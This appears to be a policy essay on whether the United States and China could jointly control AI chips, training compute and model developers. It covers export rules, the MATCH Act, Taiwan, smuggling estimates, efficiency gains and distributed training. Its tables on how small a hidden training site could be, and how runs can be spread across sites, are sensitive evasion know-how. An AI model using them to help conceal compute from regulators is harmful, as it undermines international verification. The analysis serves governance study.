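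On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved towards monitoring how AI chips are used. Its new rule requires licences for the most advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a licence before providing large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

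This second part could help a US–China agreement, because it regulates the use of chips after their sale. The department could write a similar rule for any company from a non-party that wanted to rent computing power above a threshold. The Emirati owner of the French company's data centre would then need an American licence for the training run, even if it had bought the chips years earlier. Enforcement would be harder, because American officials would have to find out about the run. The main penalty would be to refuse the owner chips or services in future, which an owner with all the chips it needed might accept.

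### What the supplier states have agreed to, and what they resist

The United States has also relied on diplomacy. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let an export licence for an EUV machine lapse in 2019, and no Chinese factory is known to have received one. In 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for some DUV machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. In October 2023 the United States applied its own licensing to two more ASML models. A year later the Dutch government extended its controls to those models so that ASML would apply to The Hague for licences instead of Washington, which left the restriction on China much the same.

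In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan both imposed export controls beyond those listed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate such controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a 2026 commentary from an American think tank, therefore goes too far in arguing that they cannot do so. It argues more convincingly that new controls need lengthy domestic work and that recent American threats against a NATO ally have made cooperation unpopular. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has also lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier arrangements.

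South Korea has resisted less openly, partly because its companies are more exposed. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory in large factories in China. In 2025 the United States withdrew their standing permission to send American equipment there, then allowed shipments for 2026 under licences that Washington must renew each year. China has also put pressure on the two companies. In December 2025 it began requiring chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese makers, although, according to CSIS, Samsung and SK Hynix have received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines.

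The main dispute now is over the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democratic US senator introduced in April 2026. It calls on allies to ban sales of a wider range of chipmaking machines to China and the servicing of machines already there. A foreign company that did not comply could lose American components, software or customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*.

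IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely ill-advised", and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

ASML also has money at stake, since China provided 27 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to CSIS. Morningstar, an investment research firm quoted by ABC News, thought the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, or 15 to 21 per cent of ASML's 2025 total. But it also expected ASML to sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand is so strong. If that is right, the Dutch objection is at least as much about who decides what ASML can export as about lost sales.

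The MATCH Act was close to a vote in early December but was not yet law. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, to which supporters had attached the act. The same day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had warned that the act was too broad and might slip into next year. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) summarised a later Bloomberg report that the act was in the House's version and on track to pass within days. On 9 December the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to argue against the act.

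A US–China agreement would have a different purpose, and the Dutch might find it easier to accept. ASML would lose few customers if it refused to equip new factories in the Gulf, whereas China is one of its largest markets. But the Dutch would still object to taking orders from Washington, and the agreement would mean taking orders from Beijing too.

Coercion would also be risky. If the United States cut ASML off from the light source made in San Diego, ASML could not build EUV machines, and TSMC would soon struggle to expand production for Nvidia. The threat is believable when the Dutch only have to give up some sales to China, but less so when they would have to give up something they consider vital.

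### What China controls

China's most direct control over the supply of AI chips comes from making its own. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, a Chinese foundry, makes them with DUV machines. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese factories still depend on foreign tools. CSIS estimates that Chinese machines meet only about 1 per cent of the country's lithography needs, and says that China's two main memory producers rely heavily on ASML.

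Chinese exports of AI chips have also been small. In 2025 Huawei was offering a few thousand of an older model to buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia. An agreement with a low training limit would still have to cover them, because 3,000 such chips, each running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks. A joint embargo would need China to stop those sales, because only Beijing can do so reliably.

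China has far more power over minerals. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium. Rare earths are metals whose uses include strong magnets, such as those in the motors that position wafers in chipmaking machines. Gallium matters more for radio and power electronics than for AI processors, which are mostly silicon.

In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, some carmakers in Europe, Japan and the United States had to stop production lines. On 9 October, the Chinese commerce ministry announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made product would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value. Officials would decide case by case whether to license exports for making advanced chips.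 Shipping an ASML machine from the Netherlands to Taiwan could have required Beijing's permission.

Trump and Xi met three weeks later, and China suspended the October rule until 10 November 2026. In return, the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set that suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. It is unclear whether the two governments extended their suspensions. China's suspension never covered the April 2025 licensing system. In April 2026, China also issued supply-chain security regulations that, according to CSIS, combine its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in a single framework.

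China has already used this kind of pressure on a supplier state. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, and the shortage shut down Honda plants in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order that November.

Under a joint agreement, China could use its minerals to push the Netherlands towards compliance instead of punishing it for following Washington. This pressure would be a crude way to enforce a rule about AI, because a shortage of magnets would hurt carmakers and hospitals long before it stopped a training run. It would also work less well each time, since buyers respond by stockpiling and opening mines elsewhere.

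### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has been organising its suppliers without China. In December 2025, the State Department launched Pax Silica to make AI supply chains less dependent on Chinese minerals and manufacturing. Seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its first declaration, which was non-binding. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by June 2026. Some participants joined without signing. Tom's Hardware described Taiwan as an invited participant in summit sessions, but not a signatory. The Netherlands began as a "non-signing partner" and signed later in 2026, while still objecting to the MATCH Act.

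On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Israel, Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration. Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands were likely to sign within days, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

The signatories said they would protect sensitive technology, including software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge that could give a hostile power a military or intelligence advantage. They said they would also protect critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and communications networks. They promised to coordinate against economic coercion, rely less on vulnerable suppliers and set up five working groups, including one on technology security.

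The declaration is a political commitment. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) noted that it creates no trade bans or treaty-like duties and leaves specific measures to later decisions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) pointed out that the declaration also does not say who will pay for the work. The declaration does not limit AI training or require any signatory to refuse anyone chips.

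Still, the group could be useful to a US–China agreement. It already brings together most of the governments whose companies supply the AI industry, and a related American project would use coded records to verify sensitive cargo, starting in Panama. A similar system might help track chips. But the group's members have agreed to protect their supply chains from China, and the agreement would make China a partner in controlling those chains. Although the declaration does not name China, its language about coercion and unauthorised technology transfers is plainly aimed at Beijing.

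### Chip controls between the two partners

The chip rule of 16 November came out three days before Trump and Xi met. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling, and that Trump often takes such steps before meeting Xi. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Condemns US Chip Curbs on Five Nations Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026). China promised countermeasures if necessary.

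In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began to review applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). That made the H200 approvals in May possible. Beijing has therefore seen the same administration loosen chip controls and then tighten them within the year, without any change in a treaty.

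This history would make a joint embargo harder to negotiate. China would probably ask for reliable access to chips or chipmaking machines in exchange for helping to deny them to others, and it would want more than a licence that Washington could withdraw. The MATCH Act could make this harder for Washington to offer, because a president may need Congress to lift restrictions that Congress has required. CSIS warned that a new law of this kind would limit the administration's flexibility in its talks with China.

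China also has reason to be cautious about an agreement because each new American restriction encourages it to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, it will need an agreement less, but its cooperation will matter more because Chinese factories could then supply countries and companies outside the agreement on a large scale. Joint control is technically easiest now, while those factories are weak, but the rivalry that has kept them weak also makes Beijing less willing to join.

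### Taiwan

Taiwan's disputed status is a bigger problem for a chip agreement than for most treaties, because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the great majority of AI chips. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory. The United States does not recognise Taiwan as a state, but it takes no position on the island's sovereignty and deals with it unofficially. An agreement would have to cover TSMC's factories without settling the dispute.

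The agreement could avoid mentioning Taiwan. Each party would promise to control AI chips "within its jurisdiction", and the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to restrain TSMC. But China could claim that its promise covered Taiwan and so gave it a right to regulate TSMC. The United States would have to reject that claim in writing, and China might then refuse to sign.

Another approach is to let Taiwan take part as something other than a state. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory". A 2000 treaty on fishing in the western and central Pacific is a closer model. Taiwan could not join it as a state, so the negotiators allowed it to accept the treaty's rules in a separate document as a "fishing entity". China and Taiwan both belong to the fisheries commission that the treaty created. A chip agreement could create a similar category,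 such as "semiconductor manufacturing entity".

Inspection would be difficult whatever the agreement called Taiwan. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the body that monitors chip factories would answer to both the United States and China. Taiwan's government would be very reluctant to let inspectors who reported to Beijing into its most valuable factories, and TSMC would worry about its trade secrets. Inspectors from other countries could do the work, as IAEA inspectors do at Taiwan's nuclear sites, but China would then have to trust their reports about a company it considers to be on Chinese territory.

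Taiwan might also fear the agreement itself. The island's importance to the chip supply gives other countries a reason to defend it. If Washington and Beijing jointly decided where TSMC could sell, people in Taiwan might reasonably wonder what else the two governments had agreed to. The United States could probably force TSMC to comply anyway, since the company needs American machines and sells most of its output to American customers. But the United States has promised to help Taiwan defend itself, and it would be making Taiwan follow rules written with Beijing, which threatens the island.

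### Which levers the two powers own

By themselves, the United States and China can stop most sales of finished AI chips. American law covers Nvidia and its American competitors, and Beijing can order Huawei not to export. These controls are nearly enough to prevent new supplies, other than smuggled chips, from reaching a country like the United Arab Emirates, which cannot make AI chips and would need many years to learn. The two governments would not need any third state's formal consent, although they would want help from customs officers in places such as Singapore.

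The United States can block a new chip factory by withholding its own machines, but lasting control over who makes chips depends on decisions by Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese authorities and companies. So far they have mostly gone along with Washington when it pressed hard, usually after bargaining over the terms. They did so to restrain China, which several of them also fear. This is fair evidence that they would help keep chips from a distant country, but much weaker evidence that they would accept restraints on themselves.

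South Korea is the clearest example of a country that the United States and China could not pressure without seriously harming the American AI industry. It has companies that design AI chips, Samsung could make the processors, and SK Hynix could supply the memory. If the United States withheld spare parts and software, production would suffer, perhaps within months. But Nvidia would also quickly run short of memory if South Korea stopped exporting it. China could add pressure by withholding minerals, but that would hurt the same memory factories that supply Nvidia.

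## How much AI can be built with chips the agreement does not control

Even if nobody sold another AI chip to countries outside the agreement, millions of chips would already be running there. Controlling the supply of new chips would still largely determine whether anyone could build models as big as today's best, as supporters of chip control assume. It would do much less to prevent the smaller models that the draft by Scher and colleagues would also forbid, and better training methods keep reducing the number of chips that any given ability requires.

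### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's figures, about 18 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is outside the United States and China. Epoch AI works mainly from customs records. It can do this because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American share is still growing. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the United States took 78 per cent of the new computing power in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips.

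An earlier count by Epoch AI, in May 2025, added up known clusters of chips instead of shipments and got a similar result. It put the United States' share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent.

The world total is less certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Liang (2026) reported that in July just over 60 very large data centres accounted for about 12 million, or 27 per cent of the total, which implies a world stock of roughly 44 million. Liang's count includes some sites still under construction, so 44 million may be too high, but it fits how fast the stock has been growing. On that basis, about eight million H100-equivalents are in third countries.

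Some of those chips belong to American companies. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and they have data centres in many countries. The US government could control the use of those chips through their owners. The owners of the rest are harder to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of the world's computing power to "Other" customers and leaves out smuggled chips.

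Chips already installed quickly become a smaller share of the world's AI computing power, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). If that continued, the chips installed today would make up 30 per cent of the total in a year, 9 per cent in two years and less than 3 per cent in three. Growth may be slowing a little. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total grew at that rate, today's chips would make up 16 per cent of it after two years.

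This helps the agreement only if the United States and China keep building, because an old chip remains just as useful for breaking a fixed cap on training. Scher and colleagues object to plans that would track only new chips, arguing that the risk comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips", whatever their share of the world's stock.

Chips wear out slowly. If one in ten failed each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find the existing chips as well. At recent growth rates, a coalition that started in late 2027 would have to locate about three times as much computing power as one that started now.

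### What smuggling shows about leaks

American controls on chip sales to China are the best available test of how well an embargo holds. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's. The 90 per cent range for the number smuggled was 290,000 to 1.6 million.

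Epoch AI estimated that number in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. After an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers, this method gave about 700,000.

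The weakest part of the estimate is the guess about what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's middle value was 25 per cent, but it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If only 10 per cent comes to light, the known cases imply eight times as much smuggling as they would if 80 per cent did.

Other estimates are close but not fully independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's count of sellers also draws on the CNAS method, so an error in that method would affect all three estimates.

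Most of the court cases remain unproven. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, a US server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of them reached China, in April and May 2025, but prosecutors appear to believe that at least half of the total went there. A much smaller case, involving the company Hao Global, produced a plea deal covering 1,776 chips. No court has ruled on Megaspeed, the South-East Asian company that the US government has since blacklisted. Reporters found that it had imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia could account for some 86,000.

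Trade records also suggest that chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap does not prove smuggling, because customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently.

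Enforcement has increased since then, but chips are still getting through, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

A joint embargo may work better than this record suggests. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal in China, and if Beijing helped enforce the embargo, smugglers would lose their best market. But a hidden project might need only a tiny fraction of the chips already smuggled.

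### How large a hidden site could be

Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are uncertain about 1,000 chips and think a site with fewer than 100 would be difficult to find. Larger sites are easier to find partly because they use more electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. A site with 100,000 H100s therefore needs as much power as a small city, while one with 100 needs about as much as a supermarket.

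The table compares those sizes with two training runs. One uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft would allow. The other uses 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Our World in Data's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. That is the highest figure for any model in the database, though many of the newest models have no estimate. The times assume that the chips run at half their top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but imprecise. For each H100, that is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Training with more precise arithmetic could take two or three times as long.

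| H100s at the site | Power needed | Could governments find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Easily | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Probably easily | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | Uncertain | 12 days | 30 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | With difficulty | 4 months | 300 years |
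| 16 | 22 kilowatts | With difficulty | 2 years | 1,900 years |

A developer that wants to match today's largest training runs needs a site that is hard to hide. The French company with 35,000 H100s near Abu Dhabi would also be conspicuous. But a developer could exceed the draft's limit in about four months with 100 chips, in a building few people would notice. With a thousandth of the chips thought to have been smuggled into China, it would take under three weeks.

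A coalition could enforce a high compute threshold on outsiders largely by watching for big data centres, but to enforce one as low as 10²⁴ FLOP it would have to know where the chips went. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying mainly on tracking chips, because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to detect. Tracking works best for chips made after it begins. For the millions already in third countries, the coalition would depend on old sales records and whatever the owners chose to reveal.

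The draft's limits on training are so low that someone could break one with the few chips it lets people keep unmonitored. Nobody in a member country could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which many small companies could afford. At the speed assumed in the table, they would take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which a training run requires approval, and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which training is banned outright.

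### How better methods shrink a training run

That two-year wait offers protection only as long as a dangerous model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, through better data and better model designs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year.

Suppose the amount needed falls by a factor r every year. The time until a training run of 10²² FLOP can do what one of 10²⁴ does today, a hundredfold reduction, is then:

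years = log(100) ÷ log(r)

With r = 3, someone with 16 H100s could, in about 4.2 years, produce in a week what would take them two years now.

The result is sensitive to r. The EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a reference page that draws on Epoch AI's research, says that the efficiency of training methods for language models doubles every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of five to 14 months. That range corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement each year. The table also includes two invented rates, one for a world in which governments have suppressed most research and one for a world in which AI systems speed it up.

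| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until 10²² FLOP does what 10²⁴ does today | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does what GPT-6 Astra's training did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (invented, research suppressed) | 17.5 | 26 |
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the estimates) | 7.8 | 11.5 |
| 2.8-fold (middle estimate) | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the estimates) | 2.8 | 4.1 |
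| 10-fold (invented, AI speeds up research) | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The last column matters most to someone worried about cyberattacks or other misuse. After a little over six years at the threefold rate, a hundred hidden chips could produce a model as good as GPT-6 Astra in about four months. Someone worried about superintelligence would care more about models better than Astra, which would take longer, though nobody knows by how much.

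The draft's limit has already eroded somewhat. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when it came out in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. If the computing needed has since fallen threefold a year, an equally good model would now take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or half the limit. Scher and colleagues expected that by the time any agreement took effect, models trained at the limit would be more capable than models trained with that much computing were when they wrote.

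The table is only a rough guide. It assumes that savings found on very large models apply equally to models hundreds of times smaller, which may not be true, and that an outsider learns of each improvement as soon as someone makes it. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A jump of that size at the start of an agreement would shorten the 4.2 years to 2.4, with little warning.

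It is also unclear whether past rates are a guide to the next few years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the existing trend on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention the possibility that AI is now speeding up AI research, but note that this is a single data point. The score also measures how good the best model is, which can improve through more chips as well as better methods.

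The cost of running models has been falling faster than the computing needed for training, and people sometimes quote the faster figure as if it applied to both. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data, and newer chips have improved a lot in both. It would be wrong to put 4.6 into the formula, which would then give three years, because the figure includes newly installed chips and doesn't measure how much computing a training run needs.

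Chip control also weakens as models need less computing power to run, because an outsider that already has a capable model can get more work out of the same chips. Some models also give better answers when they reason for longer. Scher and colleagues regard this as an early sign that abilities may come to depend less on large training runs, which their agreement is best at stopping.

### Training across many small sites

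An outsider might also spread one training run over several sites, each small enough to escape notice. This used to be impractical because chips that train a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data after every step, over special cables within one building. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps and then share a compressed summary of what it has learned, which an ordinary internet connection can carry.

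Developers have publicly used such methods. In November 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, using up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. It trained on one trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which the draft would require approval. Covenant-72B, released in early 2026, has 72 billion parameters and trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft's outright limit.

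These projects show that scattered training can reach the range the draft is meant to control. They are still far from the frontier, since GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as much computing as Covenant-72B. Repeating Astra's training in four months would take about a thousand sites of 100 H100s each, even if the scattered chips worked as efficiently as chips in one building. The staff of that many sites probably couldn't keep the project secret for four months. Ten such sites are more plausible, and together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks.

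Neither project was trying to hide, and a secret one would have to avoid attracting attention through its purchases, staff and internet traffic. Even so, Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments might have to monitor relatively small data centres for this reason. For sites that inspectors can enter, they suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast links inside it but only a slow link to the outside, which would be enough to send text to customers but not to take part efficiently in a larger training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. These limits would not address a site in a third state that refuses inspectors.

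### Restricting research as well

Defenders of chip control mostly accept that it weakens over time. The draft addresses this mainly by restricting research too. Members would forbid work that advances general AI or undermines monitoring, but allow narrower applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs the agreement allows, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign that someone had done forbidden work.

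If this slowed progress to the invented 1.3-fold rate, the 4.2 years would become about 17.5. A longer delay would probably require progress to stop almost completely.

Restricting research would have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues call it "controversial and normally a bad idea" and defend it only as necessary. A government would have to decide which mathematics and computer science its citizens may work on, and the line between general and narrow AI is not sharp. A method for training a translation system more cheaply may work just as well on a much more general model. Governments could also keep the power to question researchers about their work after the reason for it has gone.

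The bigger problem with third states is that the restriction binds only members. A professor in a country outside the agreement could publish a better training method, and anyone could read it without owning a chip. Denying that country chips would slow its research, because new methods need testing, but small tests need few chips. Tens of thousands of researchers may be few enough to watch if they all live in member countries. If a few hundred of the best moved to non-member countries, the members would have to persuade those countries to restrict them, and would face the same difficulties as in getting any outsider to consent.

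AI may also do some of the research. Scher and colleagues' draft lets people keep using existing models, which can help write code and design experiments. The draft mainly controls training, but they say that if AI can do a substantial part of AI development, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would be more invasive. Interviewing human researchers also becomes less useful as existing models become able to do more of the research.

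### Lowering the limits

Another reply is to lower the thresholds as methods improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold a year, the coalition would have to cut every limit threefold a year to keep that level out of reach. The cap of 16 H100s outside monitored sites would fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and one after two and a half. About a year later it would cover the best gaming cards, which do perhaps a third as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. After 4.2 years, any training run above 10²⁰ FLOP would need approval, and one H100 can do that much computing in little more than a day.

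At that point the agreement would be regulating ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and say that trying would be morally undesirable. They cite this as a reason to restrict research early, so that the limits don't have to fall that far.

Lower limits would also change the terms for other countries. If the coalition refused to sell them graphics cards as well as AI chips, more governments would have a reason to resent the agreement, and smugglers would have far more customers.

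### Settling for delay

Chip control could be useful even if it works for only a few years. On the threefold estimate, the draft's limits would hold abilities down for about four years, even without any restriction on research. A country with few chips might take considerably longer than that to make use of each new method.

This is a reasonable defence of an agreement whose members want it to last only a few years, but it poorly suits the halt that Scher and colleagues want, which could last for decades. They would end the halt only when, among other conditions, researchers had reliably solved problems of AI control for years and there was broad agreement that their methods work. The erosion starts immediately, and nobody can say when those conditions would be met.

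A delay would also harm people who may get nothing from it. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, and impose losses on companies and financial markets. If the time is wasted, members will have accepted these losses only to face the same danger a few years later, perhaps in a worse form. Their chips would still be in the data centres, and any research that had continued would have made each chip more productive, so if the agreement collapsed, several years of progress could happen at once.

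Scher and colleagues considered a version that would avoid this by dismantling existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to stop it. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because people could go on using them safely, and because they thought governments would accept this more easily.

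## Whether private developers can be reached

Limits on chips do little to limit the spread of finished models, which can be sold, published or stolen. To control that spread, the United States and China would have to influence the companies that develop the models. Their power over a company depends on where it is based and what it needs from them.

| Private actor | What works | What fails |
|---|---|---|
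| Developer based in the United States or China | Orders, licences and informal pressure from its own government | Voluntary promises, once breaking them pays well |
| Its foreign subsidiaries and cloud customers | Cutting off models and computing power that the parent company hosts | Recalling a copy already on a customer's machines |
| Developer elsewhere that uses American or Chinese chips | Conditions on new chips and rented computing power, or a law in its own country | Direct orders from Washington or Beijing |
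| Person or business running a downloaded model | Rules for large hosting companies and business users | Recalling the model or searching private machines |
| Criminal group | Keeping the model away from it, and arrests where the local police cooperate | Legal duties and offers |

### How Washington took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that the company would need an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and Mythos 5 was for cybersecurity professionals. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

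The government had apparently heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Two weeks later the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again. DW reported that the department then lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and fix them.

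This is the best recent evidence that a government can control a developer on its own territory. The government needed only one letter, not a treaty or a new law. The letter also affected foreign customers who had no duty to obey the Commerce Department, because Fable ran on machines that Anthropic controlled or rented. A French business that had built a product on Fable lost the model as quickly as an American one did. Foreign subsidiaries are in much the same position, since they can't offer a model that the parent company has switched off.

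The legal basis for the letter is less secure. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, or remote access to one as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department the power it claimed in the letter. One Anthropic customer, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. If courts accept its argument, Washington may need a new law before it can promise Beijing to limit foreign use of hosted models.

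Other developers took notice. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It launched the model more widely in July, after the administration approved. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that steps like these amount to licensing, although Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

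In August the administration finished a framework for reviewing new models, but it has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unresolved issues, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Secrecy would be a problem for an agreement with China because Beijing could not easily tell whether Washington was applying the rules as promised.

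The White House accord of 29 September is less strict. Six AI companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

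In December, Reuters reported that the six had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A company that missed the deadline would not break any law, but it might hesitate to miss it after seeing in June what the government can do to a developer that displeases it. That pressure depends on who is president, though, and China would probably want something more durable in exchange for binding its own companies.

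### What Beijing can require before a release

China has a more formal system. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes mandatory registration and testing of models, backed by technical standards. He thinks China built it without dramatically slowing innovation. Under rules from 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China must first assess its safety and register it. The assessment standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

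Those tests were designed largely to control information. A model can fail for discussing forbidden politics, but its hacking ability gets much less attention. The 2023 rules also don't apply to services offered only outside mainland China. Chinese officials could use the testing process to enforce an agreement, but they would need to add tests for dangerous abilities and extend testing to those services.

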